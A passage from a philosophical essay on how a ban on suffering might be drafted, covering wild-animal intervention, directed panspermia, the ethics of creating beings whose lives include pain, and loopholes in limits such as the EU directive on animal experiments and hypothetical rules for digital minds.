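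HedWeb's *Objections*, an essay on Pearce's website, replies that waiting for full understanding makes no sense in an emergency, since people pull a drowning toddler out of the water without knowing whether his grandson will be a Hitler. But the comparison supports only small rescues, because nobody has particular reason to expect a toddler's descendants to be monsters, whereas ecologists can say in some detail how removing a predator might go wrong. The philosopher Catia Faria also denies in *Tractability* (2023) that wild-animal suffering is intractable. *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026) argues that research alone is not enough while animals are suffering now, and supports interventions with large benefits and relatively small ecological risks. Delon and Purves could accept much of this, because they leave aside local acts such as pulling a fawn out of an icy lake.

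They add that someone whose scheme goes wrong does harm, while someone who leaves nature alone only allows it. Drafts 2 and 4 could then conflict, as Drafts 1 and 4 do when committing one torture would prevent five. If reprogramming lions would save a million zebras from agonizing deaths but cause a thousand lions to starve in agony, Draft 4 would require the scheme and Draft 2 would forbid it.

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka object to intervention because they think wild animals form sovereign communities, with a claim to live in their own way on their own territory, much as nations do. In their view, outsiders may sometimes help but may not take over. Critics can answer that a state in which nearly all the children starved or were eaten would have a weak claim to be left alone. Sovereignty is a better objection to turning lions into herbivores than to vaccinating them, since vaccinated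 lions still live as lions do.

Other opponents value wildness for its own sake. In *Born to Be Wild*, Walker asks whether wildness has lexical priority over suffering. If it does, no amount of agony could justify even a slight loss of wildness, which is hard to believe. If it doesn't, enough agony would justify interfering, and there may already be enough. Someone who denies that wildness has lexical priority can still oppose schemes that would destroy a great deal of it for an uncertain benefit. Draft 4 gives no weight to wildness or sovereignty, so its drafters would have to decide whether to leave room for them.

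### Rescue missions to other worlds

If a duty to help doesn't depend on who caused the suffering, it seems to extend to suffering on other planets. Pearce calls sending machines to relieve suffering in alien ecosystems "cosmic rescue missions". The essay on HedWeb argues that if animals on another planet are in agony and someone could help them, there is a presumptive case for helping. It describes self-copying robotic probes, which might take millions or tens of millions of years to cover one galaxy.

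According to the essay, concern about alien suffering rests on many uncertain assumptions. Life may be extremely rare, or seldom evolve beyond microbes. Present instruments could not detect an alien animal, let alone its pain. The main reason to expect pain is convergent evolution. If moving creatures elsewhere also evolved nervous systems, pain would help them avoid injury, as it does on Earth.

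Draft 4 doesn't say whether people must search for suffering they don't know about. A passer-by who sees a child drowning has to help, but nobody expects her to check every pond in the county. If the duty covered only known suffering, a civilization could avoid any duty to aliens by never building telescopes that could find them. If it also covered suffering that people would have discovered by searching, they would have to search every place they could reach.

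Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, shares Pearce's wish to reduce suffering but doubts that going into space would help. Aliens may not exist or may not be sentient. If they do exist, environmentalists would want to leave alien habitats alone, and other people wouldn't want to pay to intervene. Spacecraft could more easily carry life to new planets than help aliens, and settlers could use starlight to run enormous numbers of computations, some of which might suffer. He gives about a 70 per cent probability that colonizing space would cause more suffering than it reduced, ignoring happiness. This is one person's estimate for colonization in general, and a civilization that sent only rescue probes might do better if it could keep to that purpose for millions of years.

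Nobody has a serious estimate of how often such probes would do harm, but there are reasons to expect it often. Ecologists struggle to predict the effects of intervening in ecosystems they have studied for decades, and the probes would start with no knowledge of a new planet's ecosystems. They would also have to recognize pain in bodies unlike any on Earth. Pearce thinks only AI could make the journey, and because he believes digital computers can't be conscious, he asks how such machines would tell which creatures feel anything. The probes couldn't easily get advice, since one 10,000 light years away would wait 20,000 years for an answer. Stray microbes might also do damage. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia* warns that life from Earth could take the resources native life depends on and starve it to extinction.

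For now, these doubts make Draft 4 easy to satisfy in space, because suffering that nobody can find or safely relieve isn't preventable. A permanent rule would still apply if people later became able to find and safely relieve it.

### Spreading life to new worlds

Unlike leaving alien animals to suffer, sending life to a dead planet is an act rather than an omission. Directed panspermia is the deliberate seeding of lifeless worlds with microbes, in the hope that a complex biosphere will eventually evolve there. Sandberg and Soryl (2025) explain in *To seed or not to seed* that theories on which life has value in itself support the idea, partly as insurance against extinction on Earth, but that seeding also risks creating suffering on an astronomical scale.

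In *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* (2021), Gary O'Brien argues against seeding other planets with life. Natural selection produces scarcity and conflict wherever it operates, so he expects suffering to outweigh pleasure on a seeded planet, as he thinks it does on Earth. Groff and Ng's correction makes that prediction less secure. But O'Brien also has an argument that doesn't depend on the balance of pleasure and pain. He holds that those who create sentient beings have duties to them, and that the senders could never fulfil these duties because the animals would evolve long after the senders had died and too far away for anyone to help.

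*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* argues that people can oppose creating wild animals because of how they suffer without wanting to get rid of existing ones, just as they can condemn conceiving a child in order to abandon it without wanting to kill orphans. Existing animals mostly try to stay alive, while a lifeless planet has no creatures trying to do so. The essay adds that a civilization can always decide to seed a planet later, but probably can't undo it afterward.

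Draft 2 might not stop a mission, however. The senders would know that agony was possible, but most capsules might fail, and those that succeeded might never produce anything more complex than microbes. People also disagree about whether creating an animal counts as causing its later suffering. A separate ban on sending living organisms to lifeless worlds would avoid both problems. Anyone could obey it by staying away from those worlds, but it would be harder for settlers, who can't travel without the microbes in their bodies.

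### Narrower duties to help

A drafter who finds Draft 4 too demanding and Draft 2 too lax could limit the duty to easy rescues whose effects are well understood. The ranger would have to shoot the dying wildebeest if she could easily spare a bullet and the hyenas would eat the carcass anyway, but she wouldn't have to redesign the savannah. Most people accept something like this limit for rescuing humans, and it is consistent with much of what Delon and Purves say about ignorance.

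The weakness of a duty to make easy rescues is that they add up. If freeing a trapped animal takes one minute, freeing 10,000 takes a week without sleep, so the duty needs a limit on the total as well as on each rescue. The duty would also grow over time. A vaccine that costs too much today may cost almost nothing in a century, and a duty that began with one wildebeest would gradually approach Draft 4. That may be right, since better tools give people more reason to help, but the drafters should expect it.

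Others would limit the duty to suffering that people have caused. Sebo (2021), in *Wild Animal Ethics*, supports reducing human-caused wild-animal suffering where people can do so respectfully and effectively. This appeals to the common idea that people should repair the harm they cause. Such a duty covers seals tangled in fishing nets and birds coated in oil, but not most wild-animal suffering. Faunalytics' *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?* points out that starvation, parasitism and predation would continue if humans disappeared.

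On Earth, it is also hard to tell which suffering people are responsible for, because a warming climate affects nearly every habitat and nobody can say which starving seals would have eaten well without it. Responsibility would be much clearer in space, where settlers on a living planet would answer for the animals their arrival harmed but not for those on worlds they had never touched. A civilization could then keep its obligations small by avoiding inhabited planets, including those where the animals most needed help.

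## Creating beings whose good lives include pain

Draft 3 forbids anyone to knowingly cause any suffering. People who send microbes to a dead planet can't know whether anything there will ever suffer, but parents know that any child who lives for long will have fevers, falls and disappointments, and will probably lose someone she loves. If having a child counts as causing the child's later pain, Draft 3 forbids having children, including children who would love their lives.

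Drafts 1 and 2 affect fewer parents. Draft 1 rarely applies, because hardly anyone has a child in order to make it suffer. Draft 2 covers only extreme suffering that the parents expect, and they can seldom expect it for a particular child. To set probability aside, suppose a couple know exactly what life their daughter Nora would have. She would have eighty good years and, at some point, one hour of agony as bad as severe torture. That hour would be about one part in 700,000 of her life.

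### Causing a pain and causing a person

A father who slaps his son causes pain, while a father whose son slips on an icy step caused the existence of someone who later felt pain. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, uses a similar distinction, taken from David DeGrazia and Frances Kamm, between imposing harm on a child and exposing the child to harm. Parents impose a harm if it follows fairly directly from conception, as a congenital condition like spina bifida does. They expose the child to harm if they create conditions in which other people, natural events or the child's own choices may later hurt the child. Sending a child to school exposes the child to bullying, infections and humiliation in class, and few people think that is wrong.

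The distinction can't defend parents by itself. A company that sells kettles with weak handles only exposes its buyers to scalding, but it is still to blame. School is different because children gain so much from it. Frick similarly thinks parents do nothing wrong in exposing a child to life's troubles, provided the child gains enough from life for it to be clearly good overall. The defence therefore depends on whether the good in a life can make up for the pain in it. If drafters ignored that question and wrote that creating a being never counts as causing its pain, designers would be free to build minds that spend their whole existence in agony.

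### The procreative asymmetry

Most people think there is a strong moral reason not to have a child for whom the bad in life would outweigh the good. Many of them also think there is no comparable reason to have a child just because it would be happy. Jan Narveson discussed this pair of judgements in 1967, and Jeff McMahan later named it the Asymmetry. It implies that Nora's parents would do nothing wrong by not having her.

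The two judgements are hard to explain together, because if a possible child's misery counts against creating it, a possible child's happiness should presumably count in favour. Narveson, as Frick reads him, explains them by holding that only people who actually live at some time matter. A miserable child who is born will suffer, but if a happy child is never conceived, no one exists to miss out on that happiness.

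This explanation fails when someone has to choose between creating two miserable lives. In Frick's example, you must create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. If you create J, only J's interests count, so you should have created K. If you create K, only K's interests count, so you should have created J. Either choice turns out to be wrong, although creating J is clearly better.

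McMahan makes the puzzle harder by arguing that coming into existence with a good life can be good for a person even though never existing would not have been worse for her. On his view, it is good for her because the good things in her life outweigh the bad ones, without any comparison to an alternative. If so, Nora's parents would benefit her by having her, and people usually have some reason to benefit others.

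Frick answers that our reasons to benefit someone depend on that person existing. Happiness matters because people matter, so if a person never exists, there is no missing happiness to regret. He compares having a child to making a promise. If you have promised to walk someone's dog, you have a reason to walk it. But being able to keep a promise is no reason to make it, while knowing that you can't keep it is a reason not to.

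He states the parents' reason in the same form. They have a reason to ensure that *if* they create a child, its life is at least worth living. They can comply either by giving the child such a life or by having no child. If nothing they do could make the child's life worth living, having no child is the only way to comply, so they have a reason not to have it. If they could give it a good life, they may choose either option. Philosophers call this a wide-scope conditional reason because it applies to the whole "if … then" statement, not only to the second half.

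Critics have attacked several parts of this account, although Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find it more plausible than earlier ones. Aaron (2022) argues that cases like promising are poor analogies. He also denies that acting for people's sake when we benefit them means we have no reason to create happy people. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Frick confuses two distinctions between kinds of reasons. Much of this dispute is about happy children, but a ban on suffering needs only the judgement about miserable ones, which nearly everyone accepts.

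### The missing premise

The asymmetry alone doesn't forbid Nora's parents from having her, though a quick argument seems to show that it does. According to this argument, each pain in her life counts against creating her, since pains help to make a life miserable, but her joys don't count in favor, since a life's happiness is no reason to create it. Every life contains some pain, so the balance of reasons would be against creating anyone.

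Frick illustrates the mistake with a tennis professional who is deciding whether to play an amateur in public. Losing would embarrass him, and winning would bring him no glory because everyone expects it. He will certainly lose some points, but that is no reason to refuse, because the points he wins will keep him from losing the match. Similarly, Nora's joys can keep her pains from being a decisive reason against creating her, without themselves being reasons to create her.

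McMahan had considered this reply and found it "strikingly ad hoc". The joys of people who already exist make up for their pains and also give others a reason to provide those joys, so he wondered why the joys of possible people should only make up for pains. Frick thinks his account explains this, because the reason to provide joys depends on the person existing. Anyone who rejects Frick's account because they think there is a reason to create happy people has even less reason to forbid Nora.

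Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, helps show what a ban would have to add. He imagines Amy, who would have sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering. He accepts that her suffering is a reason not to create her, because she could object to that part of her life even if she is glad to be alive. He also accepts that her happiness can't require anyone to create her. These two claims alone would make it wrong to create Amy or anyone else who will ever suffer. Pummer therefore adds that happiness can make it permissible to create someone, though never required.

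Anyone who argues for a ban on creating good lives with pain in them has to hold that the good in a life can't justify the pain in the same life. Benatar, Shiffrin and Schopenhauer give different reasons for this view.

### Benatar's four claims

David Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) relies on four claims.

1. The presence of pain is bad.
2. The presence of pleasure is good.
3. The absence of pain is good, even if nobody exists to enjoy that good.
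4. The absence of pleasure is not bad, unless someone exists for whom it is a deprivation.

Benatar uses them to compare a life with never existing. Nora's agony is bad and its absence would be good, so in this respect never existing is better. Her joys are good, but their absence would not be bad, because nobody would miss them. Benatar concludes that her joys give existing no advantage, so the agony alone makes never existing better, as even a pinprick would. He supports the third and fourth claims by arguing that they explain several common judgements. One is the procreative asymmetry. Another is that we feel sad about people suffering in a distant country, but not about the happy people who might have lived on an empty island.

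Benatar treats "not bad" as "no worse", which is doubtful. A quiet evening at home is not bad, but a wonderful concert may still be better. Benatar answers with an analogy between two people, Sick, who often falls ill but recovers quickly, and Healthy, who never falls ill but would recover slowly if he did. Quick recovery is good for Sick, but it gives him no advantage over Healthy, who doesn't need it. This is true of recovery because it is useful only to people who get ill, but Nora's pleasure in music doesn't cure anything.

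The analogy would work better if all pleasure were just relief from some want or pain, as Schopenhauer sometimes claimed. Simmons, in *A Thousand Pleasures are Not Worth a Single Pain*, objects that someone can wake from a peaceful sleep to beautiful music and enjoy it without having wanted it.

The third and fourth claims are also hard to reconcile. If Nora never exists, the absence of her agony isn't good for her, because there is no Nora. Benatar replies that it is good judged by the interests she would have had. But judged by those same interests, missing out on eighty good years looks bad. Frick's account can also explain, without the third claim, why nobody mourns the missing islanders, so Benatar's claims gain little support from explaining it too.

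### Shiffrin on harm without consent

Seana Shiffrin argued in 1999 that creating someone is morally troubling because it imposes serious harms without consent. She accepts that a rescuer may break an unconscious driver's arm to pull him out of a car that is about to explode, since this saves him from a greater harm. She thinks hurting someone merely to benefit him is different. In her example, a rich man can't visit or contact a neighbouring island, so he drops cubes of gold on it from a plane, each worth $5 million. One breaks an islander's arm. The islander can get the arm treated for far less than the gold is worth and admits he is better off overall, but Shiffrin still finds the rich man's act disturbing.

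Shiffrin thinks creating a person is more like dropping the gold than like the rescue. It brings pain and illness that the person never agreed to, and it doesn't save them from a greater harm, since people who never exist are not harmed by not existing. She stops short of saying that procreation is always wrong. Singh (2012), in *Furthering the Case for Anti-natalism*, thinks her argument supports that conclusion as well as Benatar's does.

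Frick suspects that consent explains the two cases better than the difference between preventing harm and giving a benefit. The rich man bypassed islanders who could have decided for themselves, whereas the unconscious driver couldn't decide anything. To test this, Frick imagines a doctor in a distant country who can't contact you but can operate on you by remote control. He amputates your hand because that is the only way to save your leg. He has prevented a greater harm, but he still seems to have acted wrongly, because the decision was yours. Nobody can decide whether to be created, so parents don't bypass anyone's decision by having a child.

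In another variation, someone breaks an unconscious stranger's arm in order to leave $5 million in his pocket. The stranger can't decide anything either, yet most people would probably object. Shiffrin's distinction therefore seems to matter for people who already exist, but it is less clear that it applies to Nora. The stranger could have kept his sound arm and tolerable life, whereas Nora's parents don't take her from an earlier condition to a worse one.

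### Whether later happiness makes up for pain

Schopenhauer thought that a later good never makes up for an earlier pain. According to Simmons, Schopenhauer argued that a life is worth living only if it contains no uncompensated evils, and that since every life contains some, no life is worth living.

Simmons reads Schopenhauer as holding that a pleasure can compensate for a pain only if the person experiences them together. Schopenhauer wrote in the margin of a notebook that pleasure and pain at different times might as well occur in two different minds. On this view, Nora's happiness on another day can't make up for her agony any more than other people's happiness can.

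One objection is that people care about their future selves. A dental patient, for example, accepts the drill because she wants to keep her teeth. Simmons replies on Schopenhauer's behalf that babies have no such concern. A teething baby doesn't endure the pain for the sake of anything, so nothing that happens later can compensate for it. On this view, the timing of a pain is oddly important. Nora's later years might make up for her hour of pain if it came at forty, during an operation she had chosen, but not if it came at three months, even though she would never remember it. The view also implies that teething alone would make any life not worth starting.

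There are other ways to resist the argument. Thomas Nagel thinks that experience itself is good, whatever we experience, so even a baby's worst moments contain something good. Schopenhauer would answer that if existence were good in itself, nobody would ever be bored. Another reply is that some goods, perhaps including bringing up a family, may belong to a life as a whole and not to any hour of it.

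Simmons, who hopes the argument is unsound, suggests the simpler reply of dropping the demand for compensation, since the good in a life may be worth the suffering even if it doesn't compensate for it. This seems the best answer. When Nora says at eighty that she is glad to have lived, she means that a life with both the agony and the happy years was worth having, not that the happy years undid the agony.

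She might have said the opposite during the hour itself, like the patient who begged his surgeon to stop. Vinding (2020) complains in *On purported positive goods “outweighing” suffering* that people who think pleasure can always outweigh suffering rarely explain what outweighing is or why they believe in it. The challenge is fair, but it works best against claims about extreme suffering, since few people with a toothache think that nothing could outweigh it.

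### The non-identity problem

If Nora complains about her hour of agony, her parents can answer that they had no way to give *her* a better life. If they had waited a month, they would have had a different child. McMahan explains in *Compensation for Wrongful Life* that this is because a child conceived at another time would come from a different egg and sperm. Some acts therefore seem wrong even though they leave nobody worse off, since the people they seem to harm would otherwise never have existed. Derek Parfit called this puzzle the non-identity problem.

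The parents' answer would excuse too much. Frick describes a woman who can have either a moderately happy child or, just as easily, a different child who will be very happy. Almost everyone thinks she has a strong reason to choose the happier child, even though the moderately happy one, if she had him, could not complain that she had made him worse off. Governments could use the same excuse for neglecting the climate. A different policy would eventually change who is born, so the people living in the damaged world would not have existed without the neglect.

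Pummer's solution is useful for a ban on suffering. Suppose a couple can have Amy, with sixty happy years and six months of suffering, or Bobby, with sixty happy years and no suffering, or nobody. Amy could object to her six months of suffering. If the only alternative were having nobody, her happiness would answer the objection, and the couple would be permitted to have her. Her happiness doesn't answer it when they could have Bobby, because his life would contain just as much happiness. They may then have Bobby or nobody, but not Amy.

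Philosophers disagree more about lives that differ only in happiness. Suppose Amy would have forty happy years and Bobby sixty, and neither would ever suffer. Pummer thinks the couple may have either. *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem* (Aaron, 2023) takes a different approach, which Pummer groups with views on which Amy could complain that her life falls short of some standard. Pummer replies with a case in which opening a fridge to get some watermelon creates a woman who lives for one contented day and dies peacefully. He sees nothing wrong with opening the fridge. A ban on suffering doesn't have to settle this disagreement, because nobody in these cases suffers.

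### Three rules

The table compares three possible rules for creating new beings. The any-pain rule forbids creating anyone who will ever feel pain. The good-life rule permits creating anyone whose life will be good on the whole. The no-agony rule permits creating anyone whose life will be good on the whole and will not include extreme suffering.

| Life | Any-pain rule | Good-life rule | No-agony rule |
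|---|---|---|---|
| Eighty good years and a stubbed toe | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Eighty good years and one hour of agony (Nora) | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Eighty years of backache, barely worth living | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Ten years of agony, then enough joy to outweigh it | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |

Justifying the any-pain rule requires an argument as strong as Benatar's or Schopenhauer's, and humanity would die out if everyone obeyed the rule. Shiffrin's argument concerns only nontrivial harms, so it wouldn't forbid creating the life with the stubbed toe.

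The no-agony rule permits eighty years of backache but forbids Nora's life, which nearly anyone would rather have. Someone who believes that no amount of good can outweigh torture will accept this result, but that belief is disputed. If Nora's parents can't prevent her hour of agony, the good-life rule gives the more plausible answer. Its weakness is that it permits the ten years of agony in the last row even if the creator could have prevented them.

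### When the maker could leave the pain out

Suppose Nora is a digital mind and a fault in her code will cause her hour of agony. Her designer knows about the fault and could fix it in an afternoon. The good-life rule allows him to leave it in. The no-agony rule requires him to fix it, but would allow him to leave in a fault that caused eighty years of backache.

A rule against avoidable pain deals better with both faults. It would forbid creating a being who will suffer if the maker could instead create one with at least as much good in its life and less suffering. The designer would have to fix the code, but Nora's human parents, who can't remove the hour of torture, could still have her. The rule matches Pummer's answer about Amy and Bobby and doesn't require anyone to decide whether eighty good years outweigh that hour.

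The rule also has to require a good life, because if every design a company can manage involves lasting agony, none of that agony is avoidable. It must also say how much effort or expense a maker must accept, since a fix might use up a country's entire income. Even with these additions, some choices remain unclear. In another of Pummer's cases, Amy would have sixty happy years and six months of suffering, while Bobby would have forty happy years and one month of suffering. Pummer leaves open whether creating Amy is permissible, but the rule as worded permits it because Bobby's life would contain less good.

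The rule would also become stricter as technology improved. Parents today can't choose a child who will never have a severe headache, but parents in 2300 may be able to. A permanent rule would then require them to use whatever selection or editing was available, which many people would resent even if it worked.

Fixing the fault in Nora's code seems to leave her the same mind, but removing other pains could change much more. If a designer removed a mind's capacity for grief, it might no longer love its friends in the same way, since part of being attached to someone is being open to grief at losing them. If the designer removed all frustration from a mind whose greatest joy is solving hard problems, the joy might go too, and the result could be a different mind. Some philosophers tie a human being's identity to the egg and sperm she came from, but software has no such origin, and nobody has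 settled how much of a mind's design can change before it produces a different mind.

The rule against avoidable pain compares the lives a maker could create, regardless of who would live them, so it doesn't need to settle this question. But it must also compare the good in those lives. A designer could argue that a mind that couldn't grieve would have shallower friendships, and that might be true.

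David Pearce's proposal to replace pain as a motive with different degrees of well-being would weaken this defence. Suppose feelings now range from −10 to +10, and engineers build a mind whose feelings range from +5 to +10. When it touches a hot stove, its well-being drops from 9 to 5, and it pulls away to get back to 9. A friend's death could cause a deep and lasting drop that never became misery. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, but this mind would still be warned of harm by the drop in its well-being.

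Adding the same amount to every reward in a simple learning program usually leaves the best behaviour unchanged, provided the program can't collect more by making the task last longer. But these rewards are not feelings. If a mind feels good or bad by comparing its present state with what it is used to, falling from 9 to 5 might hurt as much as falling from 2 to −2. If feelings have a true zero, falling from 9 to 5 wouldn't hurt at all. Everyday experience partly supports Pearce, since someone who enjoys a party less than the last one may be a little disappointed but is hardly in pain.

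If the proposal worked, designers could no longer say that a mind needs pain to learn or to protect itself. Nearly all built-in pain would be avoidable, so they would have to leave it out, but they could still create as many minds as they liked. A ban on frustrated desires would still cause problems, because a mind that has dropped from 9 to 5 wants to return to 9.

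## Loopholes in a ban on extreme suffering

Any ban that applies only above a certain intensity of suffering still lets designers build minds that feel pain just below that threshold. European laboratories have worked under this kind of ban for years. The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) limits how much pain researchers may cause animals in experiments, with one exception.

### The European limit

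Every procedure must go into one of four severity classes. The examples below come mostly from the European Union's list. The shares are from the European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026), which covers the member states and Norway in 2023.

| Class | Examples | Share of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Non-recovery | The animal is under general anaesthesia throughout and never wakes | 3.1% |
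| Mild | A scan under sedation; one dose of a harmless substance and a few blood samples | 51.9% |
| Moderate | Surgery under anaesthesia, with pain afterwards; 48 hours without food for an adult rat | 36.3% |
| Severe | Poisoning tests that end in death; inescapable electric shocks; long isolation of dogs or monkeys | 8.7% |

Article 15(2) forbids a procedure only if the pain or distress it causes is severe, will probably be "long-lasting" and "cannot be ameliorated". A researcher may therefore cause severe pain that is brief or can be relieved. Like Draft 2, the rule covers pain that the researcher expects but doesn't want.

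Under the exception in Article 55(3), a government may provisionally allow a procedure beyond the limit for exceptional and scientifically justifiable reasons. It must immediately tell the Commission and the other governments, and it may refuse to allow such procedures on monkeys and other non-human primates.

Tom Beauchamp and David Morton object in *The Upper Limits of Pain and Suffering in Animal Research* (2015) that the directive never clearly separates severe procedures that are legal from those that are banned. Its list of examples supports them, because it includes only legal ones. Article 15 also doesn't specify how many hours or days count as long-lasting. The phrase "cannot be ameliorated" is unclear too. Morphine might relieve an animal's pain but ruin the experiment, and Article 14 requires pain relief after an operation only where it is compatible with the experiment's purpose.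 On a literal reading, the ban would not apply to an animal left in pain without morphine, because morphine could have relieved the pain.

Denmark has a stricter rule that forbids "intense" pain of any length. This avoids having to set a time limit, but someone still has to decide what is intense. Danish laboratories reported 4.62 per cent of their zebrafish in the highest severity class, "severe", in 2023, up from 0.27 per cent the year before. All of them were in tests of acute poisoning. Either the Danish authorities place "intense" above "severe", or they don't think a fish in that class necessarily feels intense pain.

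### A limit that nobody reports crossing

The Commission asks each country whether any procedure exceeded the severe class. About twenty governments answered that none did in 2023, and France, Germany, Latvia and the Netherlands added that they had authorised none. Denmark wrote, less firmly, that it had "not significantly exceeded" the classification. Malta sent no account and Romania left the answer blank. Nothing in these answers suggests that anyone used the exception that year, but they don't prove that no government has ever used it.

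Laboratories reported 703,461 severe uses in 2023, or 8.7 per cent of all uses, where a use is one animal in one procedure. In 2018 they reported 976,445, or 10.9 per cent. The 2023 total included 9,294 uses of rodents in tests to find the dose or concentration that kills half the animals. It also included 34,229 uses of rodents to produce antibodies by the ascites method, in which technicians grow antibody-producing cells in a mouse's abdomen and collect the fluid.

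The limit may be working, with researchers designing experiments to stay under it, or it may be so high or vague that nobody ever has to admit crossing it. The statistics can't show which explanation is right, because the officials and researchers who apply the limit also report whether anyone exceeded it.

### A thousand hours just below the line

Suppose a ban covers pain rated 8 or more out of 10, and a jailer keeps a prisoner at 7.9 for 1,000 hours. This doesn't break the ban, though a single hour at 8 would. The table shows how many hours at 8 would contain the same amount of pain, measured as intensity times duration, under three of the readings of the pain scale discussed earlier. The last column shows the result if the jailer has to stay below 7 instead.

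| Reading of the scale | 1,000 hours at 7.9 | 1,000 hours at 6.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 988 hours at 8 | 863 hours at 8 |
| About 2.7-fold every point | 905 | 333 |
| Tenfold every point | 794 | 79 |

Someone who believes that pain at 8 differs in kind from pain at 7.9 will reject these sums, and she will see no loophole because she thinks the jailer has chosen the lesser evil. The case is a problem for drafters who chose 8 only because they needed a threshold.

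Drafters concerned about suffering at level 8 could add a margin by setting the limit at 7, but a jailer could then inflict suffering at 6.9. Lowering the limit again would leave the same loophole just below the new limit, and drafters who kept lowering it would end up banning all deliberate suffering.

A margin is still useful if the scale is steep. On the tenfold reading, it reduces the suffering the jailer can inflict by nine tenths, but on the linear reading by only about an eighth. It also helps when measurements are unreliable. Suppose people miss the level of pain they aim for by a random amount, with a standard deviation of half a point. Someone aiming at 7.9 will go over 8 in 42 per cent of cases, and someone aiming at 6.9 in 1.4 per cent. For the same reason, engineers post a weight limit well below the load that would break a bridge.

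A margin forbids things the drafters had no objection to. Under Draft 2, a limit of 7 would rule out a treatment as painful as labour, which people in the cluster headache survey rated 7.2 on average.

Another fix is to limit how long suffering lasts as well as how intense it is. The EU partly does this when it classifies procedures, since an experiment involving a bone tumour that causes long-lasting moderate pain is classed as severe. But Article 15(2) forbids severe *pain*, not every procedure classed as severe, so weeks of moderate pain seem to remain legal.

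A ban could go further and limit each person to, say, ten hours a year of suffering between 7 and 8. The jailer would have to stop after ten hours, but so would a nurse changing the dressings of a badly burned patient, unless the rule made an exception for treatment. The drafters would also have to decide how many hours at 7 are as bad as one at 8. Many people want a threshold because they don't know how to make that comparison.

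### Short episodes

If a ban covers only long-lasting agony, an agent can evade it by repeatedly interrupting the agony. Ten minutes of electric shocks, six times a day for thirty days, add up to thirty hours, but no episode lasts longer than ten minutes.

A ban can close this loophole by adding up the time each victim spends in extreme suffering. The directive similarly takes account of an animal's earlier experiments. A laboratory may normally use an animal again only if its earlier procedures were mild or moderate, it has fully recovered, and the next procedure won't be severe. A vet must also consider what the animal has been through in its lifetime. In exceptional circumstances, the authorities may allow reuse after one severe procedure, but not after more than one.

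Protecting one animal in this way can mean using another. The directive also requires researchers to prefer procedures that use as few animals as possible, and the two aims conflict whenever the choice is between hurting one mouse twice and hurting two mice once each.

A limit on duration also gives people a reason to kill. The directive requires them to kill an animal that is likely to remain in moderate or severe pain at the end of a procedure. Killing a mouse with a tumour is usually merciful. But if the law allowed a digital mind to suffer up to ten minutes of agony, its owner could comply by deleting the mind after nine minutes.

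Removing duration from the rule, as Denmark does, deals with both interruptions and early deletion, but it also means that very short pains count. A doctor who pulls a dislocated shoulder back into place may cause a few seconds of agony, and Draft 2 would forbid the procedure if she had no anaesthetic.

### Sixty copies for a minute each

Copying digital minds makes it easier to divide suffering. Suppose the law forbids agony that lasts more than a minute, and a company wants to put a digital mind through an hour of it. The company makes 60 copies and runs each one in agony for a minute.

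It could start every copy afresh, so that 60 minds each feel a minute of agony and none remembers more than that. Or it could work like a relay, saving the first copy's state after a minute, loading that state into the second copy, deleting the first, and repeating this for each copy. The sixtieth copy would begin its minute with 59 minutes of agony in its memory. If a mind's experience depends only on its state, the relay would feel exactly like an hour of torture.

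Counting across copies easily closes the relay loophole, because the limit can apply to all the agony that led to a copy's present state. Fresh copies are a harder case because, although their minutes also add up to an hour, none of them has endured an hour. A long ordeal may be worse than the same time divided among several minds because it wears its victim down. A drafter might still add the copies' time together to stop companies from exploiting the rule.

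Pooling becomes unfair once the copies have lives of their own. After ten years apart, they may differ as much as siblings do, and one could be refused a painful but useful repair because the others had used up a shared allowance. It is also hard to justify pooling the agony of 60 copies but not of 60 strangers, since a minute of agony is no worse for having happened to someone's copy. A ban on agony of any length needs no pooling, because each minute would break it.

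Speed creates a similar gap. A mind running 3,600 times faster than a human brain could go through what feels like an hour of agony in one second. If the law measured time by the clock, this would count as very brief. The law should measure time as the mind experiences it, but inspectors would then need to work out how fast experience passes in an unfamiliar machine, and nobody knows how to do that.

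### Hiding the signs

An agent can also hide the pain without reducing it. A dog paralysed by a drug can't struggle or howl, so an inspector who judged by behaviour would think it calm. Article 14(3) of the directive forbids giving an animal a drug that stops it showing pain unless the animal also gets adequate anaesthesia or pain relief.

No drug would be necessary with digital minds, because a company could train a system to say that it feels fine. The system would give the same cheerful answers whether the training had removed the pain or only the complaints. Tagliabue and colleagues had to train their models to stop denying feelings before running their behavioural tests, so developers can already change such reports in either direction.

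The natural way to close this loophole is to presume that pain continues unless whoever removed its signs can show that it has gone. The EU uses a similar presumption for colonies of genetically altered animals. If staff find an animal dead and can't tell what happened to it beforehand, they must report its suffering as severe. This removes the incentive to avoid monitoring the animals, but it also classifies some that died peacefully as having suffered severely.

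The drawbacks would be much greater for digital minds. A vet can check whether a painkiller has worked by examining the animal's heart rate and reflexes, but nobody knows how to prove that a machine feels nothing. A strict presumption would therefore forbid almost any training that affects how a system describes itself, including training meant to make it more honest. If the law applied the presumption only after a system had shown signs of distress, a careful company would train those signs away before anyone saw them.

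### Calling it something else

The 2002 US memo on torture changed which pain counted as severe by redefining the term. Smaller changes in labels can have a similar effect even when no one intends to evade a rule.

Several countries told the Commission that their severe procedures fell partly because of changes in how people classify them. France credited better training in assessing what animals actually experience, along with a change in which animals it counts. Slovakia reported nearly 50 per cent fewer severe uses and said many projects had moved from severe to moderate after a reassessment. Poland reminded laboratories to record the actual severity rather than the level in the permit.

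These changes may well have made the figures more accurate. In Latvia, for example, 35 rats in an experiment approved as moderate were recorded as mild because they served only as a comparison group. In Hungary, officials suspect that laboratories wrongly report every animal in a severe project as severe. A rule against ever lowering a classification would leave such mistakes uncorrected.

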